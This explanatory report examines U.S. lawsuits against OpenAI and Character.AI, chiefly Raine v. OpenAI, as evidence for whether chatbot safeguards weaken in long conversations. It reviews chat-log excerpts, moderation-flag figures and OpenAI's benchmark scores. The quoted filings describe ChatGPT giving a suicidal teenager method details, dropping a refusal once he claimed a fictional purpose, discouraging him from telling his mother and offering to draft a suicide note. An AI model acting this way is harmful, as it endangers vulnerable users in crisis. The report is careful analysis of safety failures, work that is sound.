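# Lawsuits and case records as evidence that chatbot safeguards fail in long conversations

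## The lawsuits, their documents and three meanings of a long conversation

Since October 2024, bereaved families and injured users have sued two chatbot companies in American courts. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, a general assistant, and Character Technologies makes Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters. Both companies use training, rules and filters to block harmful answers and steer people in crisis toward help. The plaintiffs allege that these safeguards failed people who had disclosed suicidal thoughts or were losing touch with reality, in many cases after months of heavy use.

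The lawsuits lend support to the broader claim that safeguards weaken as a conversation grows longer. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that this can happen. The court files contain some of the most detailed public accounts of such conversations, but parties to the disputes wrote most of them, and "long" can mean several things.

### The suits and their status

Megan Garcia filed the first lawsuit over a death in October 2024, after her son's suicide. She sued Character Technologies, its two co-founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project represented her. In a petition that led to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), they call her suit the first wrongful-death case in the country against an AI company. Garcia's case later settled.

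Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first such suit against OpenAI on August 26, 2025, over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They claim wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even without proof that the manufacturer was careless.

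Seven more suits followed on November 6, 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Four of the seven had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. The three living plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT brought on delusions. Eight days after filing, the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for a single judge to manage these seven cases together with Raine, writing that all eight concern GPT-4o and harms that arose in or after April 2025.

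The group of lawsuits grew while the request was pending. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Fortune (2025), the estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified the paranoid delusions of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, before he killed her and himself. Three more suits followed in January.

Judge Stephen Murphy granted the coordination request on February 3, 2026. The order covers twelve cases from four California counties, under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* and the number JCCP 5431 (for Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding). Coordination puts one judge in charge of shared pretrial work, such as the exchange of evidence, but each case remains a separate suit and may still have its own trial. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in the Adams case,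 opposed it. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 cases. The thirteenth is probably Knowlton, which Murphy left out because the court had no information that the lawyers had given proper notice of it.

Murphy also froze the cases, including any challenge to the legal adequacy of the complaints, until a permanent trial judge, Ethan Schulman, took over. In August 2026, Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side and warned them against disagreement and delay, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). A separate federal suit over the Adams and Soelberg deaths is proceeding at the same time. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April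 to dismiss or pause it.

On October 14, 2026, Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more private suits, which they expect to join the coordinated group. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately the same day. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety. That makes the states' suits closer to consumer-protection cases than to the families' claims.

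The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the coordinated group had reached 33 suits by December 1, 2026. The two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, which matters because strict liability applies to products. The court appears not to have ruled yet on whether the complaints are adequate, or to have set a trial date, so almost everything public about these cases still comes from one party or the other.

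### What each kind of document is worth

A complaint states a plaintiff's allegations but is not evidence that they are true. A lawyer who signs one in California certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that evidence supports its factual claims or, for claims the complaint specifically identifies, that further investigation will probably produce such evidence. Plaintiffs often introduce weaker allegations with the phrase "on information and belief", which means that they believe the statement but lack first-hand knowledge of it. They tend to need the phrase for events inside the defendant's company.

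The difference matters here because the complaints mix two kinds of material. Some passages quote the chat log, the stored record of messages between user and chatbot. OpenAI has its own copy of such logs, so it could easily expose a false quotation, but the plaintiff's lawyers choose which messages to quote, and their selection may mislead. Other passages concern what the company knew or could have done. The Raines allege, for example, that OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations but used that ability only for other purposes, such as blocking requests for copyrighted material, though a family cannot observe such systems directly.

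The petition for coordination needs to be read with care. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, called it "a partisan presentation" that could still be helpful. It also contains minor errors. The lawyers give Joshua Enneking's age as 32 in one passage and 26 in another, and once date the Raine suit to 2026. More seriously, they use nearly the same sentence for all five deaths, attributing each to harms "such as AI-related delusional disorder", despite the differences between the five people. Bernard and Hendrix likewise found large identical passages in the suits of the eight attorneys general, who share the same counsel. When several complaints from the same lawyers describe the same pattern, they should not be counted as independent observations, because the repetition may reflect a shared template as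 much as a shared experience.

In its formal reply, called the answer, the defendant admits or denies the allegations and sets out its defences. An answer is as partisan as a complaint, but it can include parts of the record that the plaintiff left out. In its November 2025 response to the Raines, OpenAI stated that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of his chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Even if accurate, that total does not show whether the responses changed over time. Determining this would require the date of each message urging him to seek help and the number of occasions that called for one.

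Before trial, a defendant can ask the judge to dismiss a complaint as legally insufficient. The judge then assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides only whether the law would offer a remedy if they were. Readers can easily mistake a plaintiff's success at this stage for a finding of fact. In May 2025 the judge in the Garcia case let most of the claims go forward, without deciding what the chatbot did to Garcia's son. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) interprets that ruling as treating the chatbot as a product for these claims, because they focused on specific design features. A commentary on the legal site Mondaq describes the question of whether the chatbot is a product as still open.

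Discovery comes next. Each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. This may be the most valuable stage for learning how conversation length affects safeguards, because it could produce complete chat logs instead of excerpts, along with any internal tests of how OpenAI's models behave late in a conversation. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect "terabytes" of stored data and testimony from company staff. They also expect complex protective orders, which restrict who may see the material, so the public may learn only part of it.

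Most civil cases end in settlement, which usually means a payment with no finding on who was right. If a case reaches a verdict, the jury decides whether a claim about one user is more likely true than not, under legal tests of defect and causation. It does not have to decide whether safeguards weaken as conversations get longer, so a win for either side would provide little evidence on that question. A chatbot that responded badly to one disclosure in ten, from the first message to the last, might well count as defective even though its safeguards never weakened. A chatbot could also become less reliable over a long conversation without having caused a particular death.

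### Session length, span of use and intensity

One of the October 2026 suits, which concerns the suicide of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, shows how loosely people speak of long use. In a press release from Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the family's lawyers refers to "months of philosophical conversations" with ChatGPT, while the boy's father speaks of "a few conversations with ChatGPT over three months". Both descriptions can be accurate, because the lawyer gives only the period, while the father also says roughly how many conversations there were.

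*Session length* is the number of messages, or the amount of time, in one continuous conversation. *Span of use* is the number of weeks or months over which a person uses the chatbot, across many conversations. *Intensity* is the number of messages or hours per day. Someone who opens a new conversation every morning for a year and asks two questions each time has a long span of use, but very short sessions and low intensity. Someone who talks to a chatbot for nine hours on a single night, and never again, has a long session and one day of high intensity, but almost no span. Both may send about 700 messages, so the total can't distinguish between them.

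The three measures also matter for different technical reasons. A chatbot generates each reply from the text of the current conversation, up to some limit. In a long session, hundreds of earlier messages can shape the next reply through the tone that user and chatbot have settled into, a role the chatbot has adopted, or a fiction they have built together. A new conversation starts without that text, so span of use can affect the model's behaviour only if something carries over, as with ChatGPT's memory feature, which brings details from earlier conversations into later ones. The plaintiffs in the first eight ChatGPT cases object to this feature, alleging that it "stockpiled intimate personal details" and fostered dependency. Intensity has no comparable direct effect on the model. If it matters, it is probably because the user may be sleeping less or seeing fewer people, and because heavier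 use creates more occasions for something to go wrong.

### What would count as a length effect

The claim that safeguards weaken with length can now take a more exact form. Let *L* be the amount of earlier interaction, in whichever unit is under study. Suppose that a user discloses a risk, such as an intention to end their life. The quantity of interest is the chance of an inadequate response:

P(inadequate response | disclosure of risk, *L*, model, severity, wording)

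The vertical bar means "given". There is a length effect if this probability rises as *L* rises while the model, the severity of the user's condition and the wording of the disclosure stay the same. The assessor must also apply the same fixed standard of "inadequate" to early and late responses. Because *L* can stand for session length, span of use or intensity, there are three possible length effects, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

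Each condition rules out a different rival explanation. Companies replace and adjust their models, so a user who writes in January and again in July may be using different software under the same name. The user may also become more unwell over those months, which makes the later disclosures harder to handle. Wording can also shift from a plain statement to a hint or a line in a story, and a safeguard that catches the plain statement may miss the others at any point in a conversation.

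A length effect also differs from cumulative exposure. If a chatbot responds inadequately to 2 percent of disclosures, whether they come in the first message or the thousandth, it has no length effect. Yet a user who makes 50 disclosures has about a 64 percent chance of receiving at least one inadequate response (1 − 0.98⁵⁰, if responses are independent), compared with 2 percent for a user who makes one. Heavy users would then appear often among the injured even though the safeguard had never weakened. There would be a length effect if the rate rose from 2 percent early in a conversation to 6 percent for identical disclosures after 500 messages.

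Either chatbot could lead to a lawsuit in which months of use end in a terrible exchange. Anyone using a case as evidence therefore needs to establish whether the chatbot's responses to comparable disclosures got worse as earlier interaction accumulated, on which of the three measures, and what else changed in the meantime.

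## Raine v. OpenAI: seven months of messages and two readings of one chat log

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for homework. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents searched his devices afterwards and found that he had been talking to the chatbot about ending his life. Their *First Amended Complaint* (Raine and Raine, October 2025) quotes the chat log at length and dates many of the messages, so readers can check whether ChatGPT's crisis responses got worse over time. Their original *Complaint* (Raine and Raine, August 2025) gives the same chronology and usage figures. OpenAI relies on the same log to argue that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death.

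### The crisis responses in order

In late autumn 2024 Adam told ChatGPT that he felt neither happiness nor sadness. The Raines object that ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and invited him to say more, without suggesting that he see a mental health professional. A news report in the Oman Observer describes the early replies more favourably, as words of empathy and hope that encouraged him to think about what still felt meaningful.

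He first disclosed suicidal thoughts in December, after about three months of mostly ordinary use. He wrote that he never acted on intrusive thoughts but found it calming to know that suicide was possible if something went terribly wrong. ChatGPT replied that he was not alone and had nothing to be ashamed of, and that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". The reply, as quoted, includes no help line or advice to talk to anyone. If this reply was a failure, the record does not show a sound first response followed by worse ones.

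The Raines allege that, starting in January, ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods when he asked for it. They describe a "consistent" pattern over the following months in which ChatGPT supplied details, "sometimes adding perfunctory crisis resources", and then answered his further questions. This is a serious allegation, but it doesn't describe a pattern that worsened over time. The word "sometimes" also leaves open how often the crisis resources appeared and whether they became rarer.

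On March 10 Adam asked whether ChatGPT would consider him suicidal. It told him that he was describing suicidal ideation. When he mentioned preparations he had made, it called this active suicidal ideation and said that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to". The Raines then quote several undated messages in which he announced that he would kill himself that night. They write that ChatGPT answered each one with "gentle suggestions to reach out for help", and they object that it then continued the conversation. These replies recognised the danger more clearly than the December reply had, although they came three months later and after far more interaction.

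On March 21, ChatGPT dropped a refusal after one message. It had answered a question about methods and told Adam he could let it know if he was asking from "a writing or world-building angle". When he asked for something more specific, it resisted and offered crisis resources. He replied that he was building a character, and it gave him the details. The change in stated purpose seems to have been enough to end the refusal, and a tester could check whether the same two messages have the same effect at the very start of a conversation. The Raines quote the harmful answer word for word but replace the refusal with a bracketed note, "[Initially resists, providing crisis resources]", so readers can't read the full refusal.

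Adam told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts between March 22 and April 4, and its responses varied. After the first, ChatGPT told him he was not an idiot and described the attempt as a moment of vulnerability that he had survived. After the second, it expressed sympathy and then advised him on hiding an injury. When he reported an overdose on March 27, it warned him that he was in serious danger even if he felt fine, and suggested medical attention. On April 4 it gave first-aid advice and again suggested medical attention, but suggested it less strongly when he made light of his injuries.

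The contrast is sharpest within a single day. A few hours after the overdose warning, ChatGPT told Adam it was "okay—and honestly wise" not to open up to his mother about his pain. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to leave it. The chat history was barely longer than at the time of the warning, but the subject was different. ChatGPT tended to respond to physical danger with medical advice and to loneliness or secrecy with agreement.

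The most disturbing replies came in the last week of Adam's life. On April 6, ChatGPT discussed his plans for his death in aesthetic terms, and the next day it told him that the timing he proposed made "complete sense". When he worried that his parents would blame themselves, it told him he did not owe them survival and offered to help him write them a letter. The Raines' opening summary dates this exchange to five days before his death, but their main account dates it to April 10, the day before. The Raines allege that on the final night ChatGPT helped him take alcohol from his parents' cabinet unnoticed and answered technical questions about a photograph of what he had prepared.

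The Raines quote the last exchange several times, with different cuts. The summary ends one of ChatGPT's sentences with a full stop, but the longer quotation continues with a qualification. A later passage includes an appeal missing from both: "before you lean into anything final . . . Let's just talk". The appeal does not make the reply adequate, but it shows that the lawyers' cuts can greatly change a reader's impression of a response.

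The best evidence of a decline is the contrast between mid-March, when ChatGPT responded to Adam's statements of intent by suggesting he seek help, and April, when it accepted similar statements and offered to help with a letter. But by April Adam had attempted suicide several times, his plans were more definite, and he was raising different subjects. The Raines quote no winter message in which he worried about his parents' guilt, so there is no earlier reply to compare with the offer of a letter.

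The chronology also covers the span of use but gives little information about session length. ChatGPT stores each past conversation separately under its own title, and the Oman Observer reports that Adam's father found the suicidal messages by opening one of these conversations. The full log should therefore show how far into a conversation each reply came. The complaint gives dates and a few clock times, so a reader can't tell whether a bad reply came early or late in a session.

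### How much Adam used ChatGPT

According to the Raines, Adam used ChatGPT for less than an hour a day in December and for 3.7 hours a day by March, often past 2 a.m. They count a few dozen "chats" a day in January and more than 300 by April. *News Alert* (2025), a summary from the plaintiffs' side, adds a figure for March and the share of chats that contained self-harm language. In December 2025, the Washington Post published its own analysis, using data from the family's lawyers. *Chatbots under lens*, a secondhand account of that analysis, puts his use at one hour a day in January and five by March.

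| Measure | December | January | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a day, Raine and Raine | under 1 | – | 3.7 | – |
| Hours a day, *Chatbots under lens* | – | 1 | 5 | – |
| Chats a day, *News Alert* | – | a few dozen | 200 | 300 |
| Share of chats with self-harm language, *News Alert* | – | 1.6% | 11% | 17% |
| Flagged messages a week, Raine and Raine | 2–3 | – | – | over 20 |

The calculations below treat a "chat" as one message from Adam. In the ChatGPT app a chat is a whole conversation, but 200 conversations in 3.7 hours would leave just over a minute for each. Elsewhere the Raines write that Adam sent over 300 messages in a single day, and that he and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. Counting each of Adam's messages as a chat would be consistent with both figures, because 325 messages with one reply each make 650.

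It is unclear whether 300 was Adam's daily average in April or the total for his busiest days. The amended complaint mentions more than 300 chats "per day by April" in one place and more than 300 messages "in a single day" in another. If 300 was a peak, the April average was lower, and any share calculated using 300 as the average is too low.

Sources differ even on how long Adam used ChatGPT. The Raines date his regular use from September 2024, about seven months before April 11, 2025. *Key Takeaways*, by the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group and expert consultant on the case, gives eight months. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* (Silberling, 2025) reports a claim by OpenAI that covers roughly nine. OpenAI may be counting from an earlier first use, before Adam used ChatGPT regularly.

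The intensity of Adam's use rose steeply, whatever the exact numbers. The Raines say little about session length except that sessions often ran past 2 a.m., without saying when they began.

### Flags, messages and the missing failure rate

OpenAI's moderation software estimates the probability that each message contains self-harm, violence or other sensitive content. The Raines report that it flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence, including 23 with more than 90 percent. Just over half of the flagged messages therefore scored 50 percent or less.

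The Raines write that OpenAI's systems tracked all this "in real-time". But the same figures appear in the original complaint, which the family filed before discovery could have begun. Their lawyers may have obtained the scores by running Adam's log through the moderation tool OpenAI offers to outside developers. If so, the scores are evidence of what the software could detect, and discovery would have to establish what OpenAI's own systems recorded while Adam was alive.

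The plaintiffs call the escalation "unmistakable": from two or three flagged messages a week in December to over 20 by April. The Center for Humane Technology describes a tenfold increase, though these figures give about eightfold (20 ÷ 2.5). Adam was also sending about ten times as many messages. Taking "a few dozen" as 30 a day, the share of his messages that the software flagged comes to:

December: 2.5 flags ÷ (30 × 7 = 210 messages) ≈ 1.2 percent

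April: 20 flags ÷ (300 × 7 = 2,100 messages) ≈ 1.0 percent

On these figures, the weekly number of flags grew eightfold while the share of messages flagged stayed roughly flat. The calculation is rough. The Raines give no message count for December, so it compares December's flags with January's message volume. If Adam sent half as many messages in December, the share that month was 2.4 percent and later fell by more than half. If "a few dozen" meant 60, the share started at 0.6 percent and later rose. "Over 20" is also a minimum. The figures are therefore too imprecise to show a modest rise or fall in the share, but the number of flags grew about as much as would be expected from the growth in message volume alone.

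The total of 377 flags is also hard to reconcile with the reported weekly rates. Over the roughly 19 weeks from the start of December to April 11, it averages about 20 flags a week. A steady climb from 2.5 to 20 would average only about 11 a week and produce some 210 flags. If December contributed about 11, the remaining 14 weeks averaged around 25, which is already above the "over 20" reported for the end. Either the April figure was much higher than 20, or the flags peaked earlier, perhaps during the attempts in March, or they jumped in January and stayed high. The last possibility would change the interpretation most, since 25 flags among 210 weekly messages is 12 percent. A week-by-week table would show which of these happened.

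Unlike the flat share, the share of chats with self-harm language in *News Alert* rises from 1.6 percent in January to 17 percent in April. Combined with the growth in volume, that means an increase from about 3 such chats a week to about 357, more than a hundredfold. In March alone there would have been about 680, far more than the 377 flags for the whole period, so the two measures must be counting different things. *News Alert* doesn't define its measure. A search for certain words, for example, would pick up messages that the moderation software passes as harmless, and it might include ChatGPT's replies as well as Adam's messages. The amended complaint's "tenfold increase in messages containing self-harm language" sounds like a rise in the number of messages, but the tenfold rise in *News Alert* is in their share.

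Flags and self-harm language both indicate how often a dangerous subject came up, not how often safeguards failed. A length effect concerns how ChatGPT responded when the subject came up. A high count may even reflect detection working well. The figures can support a claim about cumulative exposure. Suppose that ChatGPT responded badly to a constant 2 percent of chats with self-harm language. On the *News Alert* figures, it would have given one bad response about every 15 weeks at January's rate and about seven a week at April's, even though its safeguards had not weakened.

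The Raines allege that OpenAI's image recognition correctly identified Adam's injuries in March and on April 4, but that the moderation software scored his final photograph at 0 percent for self-harm risk, even though "the system had months of context". That would be a grave failure of detection, but if the software scores each image separately, the earlier messages did not affect the result, and the same photograph would have scored 0 percent on Adam's first day. The Raines distinguish these scores from the "conversation-level analysis" that they say OpenAI could have performed.

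### OpenAI's answer and the Washington Post's count

In its answer, filed on November 25, 2025, OpenAI relies on its count of more than 100 times that ChatGPT directed the user to seek help. Claims Journal (2025), an insurance trade publication, quotes the filing as referring to "crisis resources and trusted individuals", so the count includes advice to talk to someone as well as referrals to help lines.

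The company also says Adam told ChatGPT about significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that dated from several years before he first used it. The Raines quote a message that partly supports this, in which Adam wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, according to the filing, he told ChatGPT in his last weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted. This history matters more for what caused his death than for whether safeguards weakened. A vulnerability that was there from the start can't by itself explain why a chatbot would respond differently in April than in December, though a worsening of his condition could.

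OpenAI also blames what *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) calls the boy's misuse of the platform. According to Storyboard18, an Indian news site, OpenAI says Adam bypassed safety mechanisms in violation of the terms of service. A commentary on the blog objectioneverything adds that OpenAI relied on his being under 18 and using ChatGPT without parental consent. A breach of terms may affect who is legally responsible, but it is not evidence of how well the safeguards worked.

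The claim of circumvention is more useful here because it gives a specific explanation, that the safeguard failed when Adam changed his wording, regardless of how long he had been talking. The March 21 exchange fits this. But the Raines allege that ChatGPT suggested the fictional purpose before Adam claimed it, and that this taught him how to get around the safeguard. They also say ChatGPT first gave him information about methods in January, more than two months before that exchange. Circumvention can explain the winter replies only if the log shows Adam making similar claims then.

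OpenAI argues that the family's excerpts "require more context". It gave the court more of the conversations under seal, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. Sealing may be appropriate for such intimate material, but it prevents the public from checking whether the missing context changes the meaning of the quoted replies.

The Washington Post published its analysis a month after OpenAI's answer. According to a passage from the newspaper reproduced in Currier (2025), the Raines' lawyers shared an analysis of Adam's account, and the full conversations are not public. Storyboard18 reports that between December and April, ChatGPT issued 74 suicide hotline alerts and mentioned hanging 243 times, far more often than Adam did. OpenAI's figure of "more than 100" is compatible with the Post's 74 because it includes advice to turn to trusted people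 as well as hotline alerts. A news account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harms involving AI, says that Adam's father saw messages of this kind "again and again" in the log. Both sides therefore accept that ChatGPT repeatedly referred Adam to help.

The two sides dispute how much the referrals were worth alongside everything else ChatGPT wrote, and word counts are a poor way to settle that. Matthew Raine (2025) told the Senate that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. ChatGPT's replies are often much longer than the messages they answer, which raises its count of almost any word. Help lines also often have "suicide" in their names, so a referral can add to the total that is supposed to show harm. Mentions of a suicide method are harder to excuse, but a count of them would include warnings as well as instructions.

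Totals, including OpenAI's figure, also cannot show a trend. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 377 flagged messages called for a hotline alert, that 30 of them came before February, and that all 74 alerts were responses to flagged messages. If 15 of the alerts came before February and 59 afterwards, the share of flagged messages that received one fell from 50 to 17 percent, which would look like a weakening safeguard. If only 3 came before February and 71 afterwards, the totals are the same but the share rose from 10 to 20 percent, which would look like an improving one.

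*Chatbots under lens* reports that in the final weeks ChatGPT used words like "suicide" or "hanging" up to 20 times as often as Adam did. Over the whole period, it used "suicide" six times as often, so the imbalance may have grown. This is the closest the published counts come to showing a trend, but the 20-fold figure is a peak, the two ratios cover different words, and both count referrals and harmful replies together.

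### The alleged changes to OpenAI's rules

The original complaint focused on GPT-4o's design and hurried release. In the amended complaint, the Raines allege that OpenAI also loosened its rules on self-harm twice to keep users engaged. *News Alert* describes this as a shift in legal theory from "reckless indifference" to "intentional misconduct".

In its July 2022 guidelines for how its models should behave, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse requests for inappropriate content with a phrase such as "I can't answer that". Such content included material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. On May 8, 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced these guidelines with the Model Spec. Under the new instructions, the model was to give people with mental health concerns space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources where applicable. It was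 also not to "change or quit the conversation".

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on February 12, 2025, about two months before Adam died. The Raines allege that the revision left self-harm off the list of "disallowed content" and put it under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations, where the model was to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm".

The plaintiffs sometimes claim more than the text they quote supports. They describe the 2022 guidelines as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the quoted definition covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. Adam's December disclosure does not clearly fit that definition. *News Alert* describes the February revision as downgrading the rule against encouragement, but the plaintiffs acknowledge in the amended complaint that under the revised document ChatGPT still "must not encourage or enable self-harm". The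 quoted passages support the narrower claim that OpenAI told its models to stay in these conversations and stopped listing self-harm among its forbidden subjects.

That claim still affects how to read the log, because the February text required the model to never quit the conversation and to "gently encourage" users to consider further support. The Raines describe the mid-March replies in almost the same way, as "gentle suggestions" followed by continued engagement. In those replies, the model may have been following its instructions, with no safeguard weakening. The instructions do not explain the answers about methods or the offer of help with a letter, which are hard to reconcile with a rule against enabling self-harm.

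The May 2024 change came before Adam began using ChatGPT regularly, so it could have made all of ChatGPT's replies to him worse, but it cannot explain a decline during his seven months of use. The February revision came in the middle of those months. If replies in March and April were worse than comparable ones in January, the cause could be the revision rather than the length of the conversations. It could also be updates to the model or ChatGPT's memory feature.

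The timing doesn't fully match the revision either. The December reply and the first information about methods both came before it, and a document about intended behaviour doesn't establish when the model Adam was using began to behave differently. The Raines cite the growth in his daily use, from under an hour in December to nearly four hours by March, as proof of the revision's effect, but that comparison starts two months before the revision. Adam also subscribed to ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan with higher usage limits, which could have made heavier use possible whatever the rules were.

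Someone with the complete log could partly separate these explanations by comparing replies to similar disclosures shortly before and after February 12, and by comparing early and late replies within single conversations from each period. A sudden change between the two periods would point to the revision or a model update. Replies that got worse within conversations in both periods would point to session length, unless Adam's later messages were also more severe or worded differently.

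The Raines quote OpenAI's August 2025 statement that safeguards can weaken in long interactions as an admission that the company knew of a defect. But they also call the "multi-turn degradation" account "a distraction" from the deliberate removal of a rule, and write that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning, "not even in a first exchange". If the log confirms this, the safeguards could fail without a long interaction. Plaintiffs may argue more than one theory at once, and both could be partly right. In court, OpenAI relies on Adam's earlier history and his alleged misuse of the product. Neither side's main account of his death depends on conversation length, so neither has had much reason to publish the message-by-message counts that would test whether length mattered.

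## OpenAI's statement that safeguards can weaken in long interactions

On August 26, 2025, the day the Raines filed their suit, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement about how ChatGPT treats people in distress. One paragraph covers conversation length, which plays little part in the company's legal defence. OpenAI writes that its safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and can be less reliable in long ones, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as messages accumulate. It gives the example that ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages over a long period might eventually give an answer that breaks the company's rules.

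### What the statement covers and leaves out

The hotline example nearly describes a length effect, but OpenAI doesn't compare responses to the same request. The user mentions intent at the start, and OpenAI doesn't specify what the user asks for later. OpenAI also doesn't make clear which kind of length it means. A growing "back-and-forth" suggests session length, while a long period of time could be one night or several months.

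OpenAI adds that it is looking for ways to make ChatGPT respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. This is a separate problem, because the new chat may not include the earlier messages. Carrying more context into the new chat would help, but it could also weaken safeguards in long conversations.

OpenAI does not give failure rates for short or long conversations, say after how many messages the decline begins, or describe the tests or reviews behind the claim. It also does not name the affected models, although GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default that month. It reports that GPT-5 gives over 25 percent fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, but does not break that figure down by conversation length.

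OpenAI's claim does not cover every safeguard. The company attributes the decline to the model's training, but it also runs classifiers, separate programs that score content and block replies that break the rules. OpenAI says that when classifiers miss something, it is usually because they underestimate how severe the content is. That could happen in a first message.

### An admission that may also serve as a defence

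OpenAI's statement is better evidence than the same sentence in a complaint would be. A company facing a wrongful-death suit has good reason not to volunteer faults in its product, and OpenAI can see internal tests and conversations that outsiders can't. The company also writes that it has "learned over time" about the problem, which suggests that the claim is based on more than one incident.

But the statement partly serves OpenAI's interests. It calls short exchanges common, which implies that the failures occur in unusual use. It also describes a gradual technical weakness that engineers are already fixing, which is less damaging than the Raines' allegation, made that day, that OpenAI had rushed a defective model to market. OpenAI says "recent heartbreaking cases" prompted it to publish when it did, so the hotline example may be based on one of the disputed conversations. If so, the statement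 and that case are not independent evidence. The hedged wording is equally consistent with a carefully measured effect in a minority of conversations and a general remark based on a few bad transcripts.

Raine and Raine treat the admission as proof that OpenAI hid the flaw from customers and regulators, and allege that it deliberately kept GPT-4o on the market. The phrase "learned over time" is some evidence that OpenAI knew of the flaw earlier, but it gives no date, and the plaintiffs leave open whether OpenAI found the problem before the launch or in the months afterwards. They also write that OpenAI acknowledged that people normally use ChatGPT in conversations with several rounds of messages, but the only remark about usage in the passage they quote is that short exchanges are common.

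OpenAI has denied responsibility in court but has also promised better responses to users who show warning signs, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. This promise is compatible with either side's account.

### The fall from 100 to 73.5 percent

The Raines support their interpretation with two test scores. They write that GPT-4o scored 100 percent on self-harm instructions when testers asked one harmful question at a time, but 73.5 percent in multi-turn conversations. If the tests differed only in length, these scores would be the best public measurement of how conversation length affects the model Adam used.

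The two tests also differed in difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, explains both. Recent models pass the older standard test almost perfectly, so OpenAI created a harder one, the Production Benchmarks. The new conversations are "highly multiturn", but OpenAI also designed them "specifically to be more challenging" and tells readers to expect lower scores for that reason.

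OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), from the same month, lists the scores beside those of three other OpenAI models. Each score is the share of responses in which the model did not produce disallowed content. The plaintiffs call this a success rate for "identifying" self-harm instructions, which is a different skill.

| Model | Standard test, self-harm | Production Benchmarks, self-harm intent | Production Benchmarks, self-harm instructions |
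|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.9% | 73.5% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 86.2% | 90.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.5% | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.4% | 89.3% | 89.9% |

All four models do worse on the harder test, but GPT-4o drops 26.5 points on instructions, much more than o4-mini's 9.9. The two are almost level on intent. GPT-4o seems to have had a particular weakness with instructions, which long conversations or the harder requests could have exposed.

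Another possible explanation is how OpenAI chose the conversations. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) that it built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model until August 2025, so some of those cases may have been its own failures. Suppose GPT-4o mishandles 2 percent of requests at every point in a conversation, and testers collect 1,000 conversations in which it did so. When they rerun those conversations, it will probably fail in far more than 2 percent of them, because the testers kept only those in which it was prone to fail. Its score would drop sharply even if conversation length had no effect.

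OpenAI also says its tests are typically "very long conversations seeded with undesired behavior from past models". The tested model therefore has to continue a dialogue that already contains bad answers, which another model may have written. Language models tend to imitate the preceding text, so earlier bad answers could make another one more likely. Real conversations may go wrong this way, but an equally long conversation full of good answers might not. OpenAI wrote this description three months after the GPT-5 card, and it may not fit every conversation in the August test.

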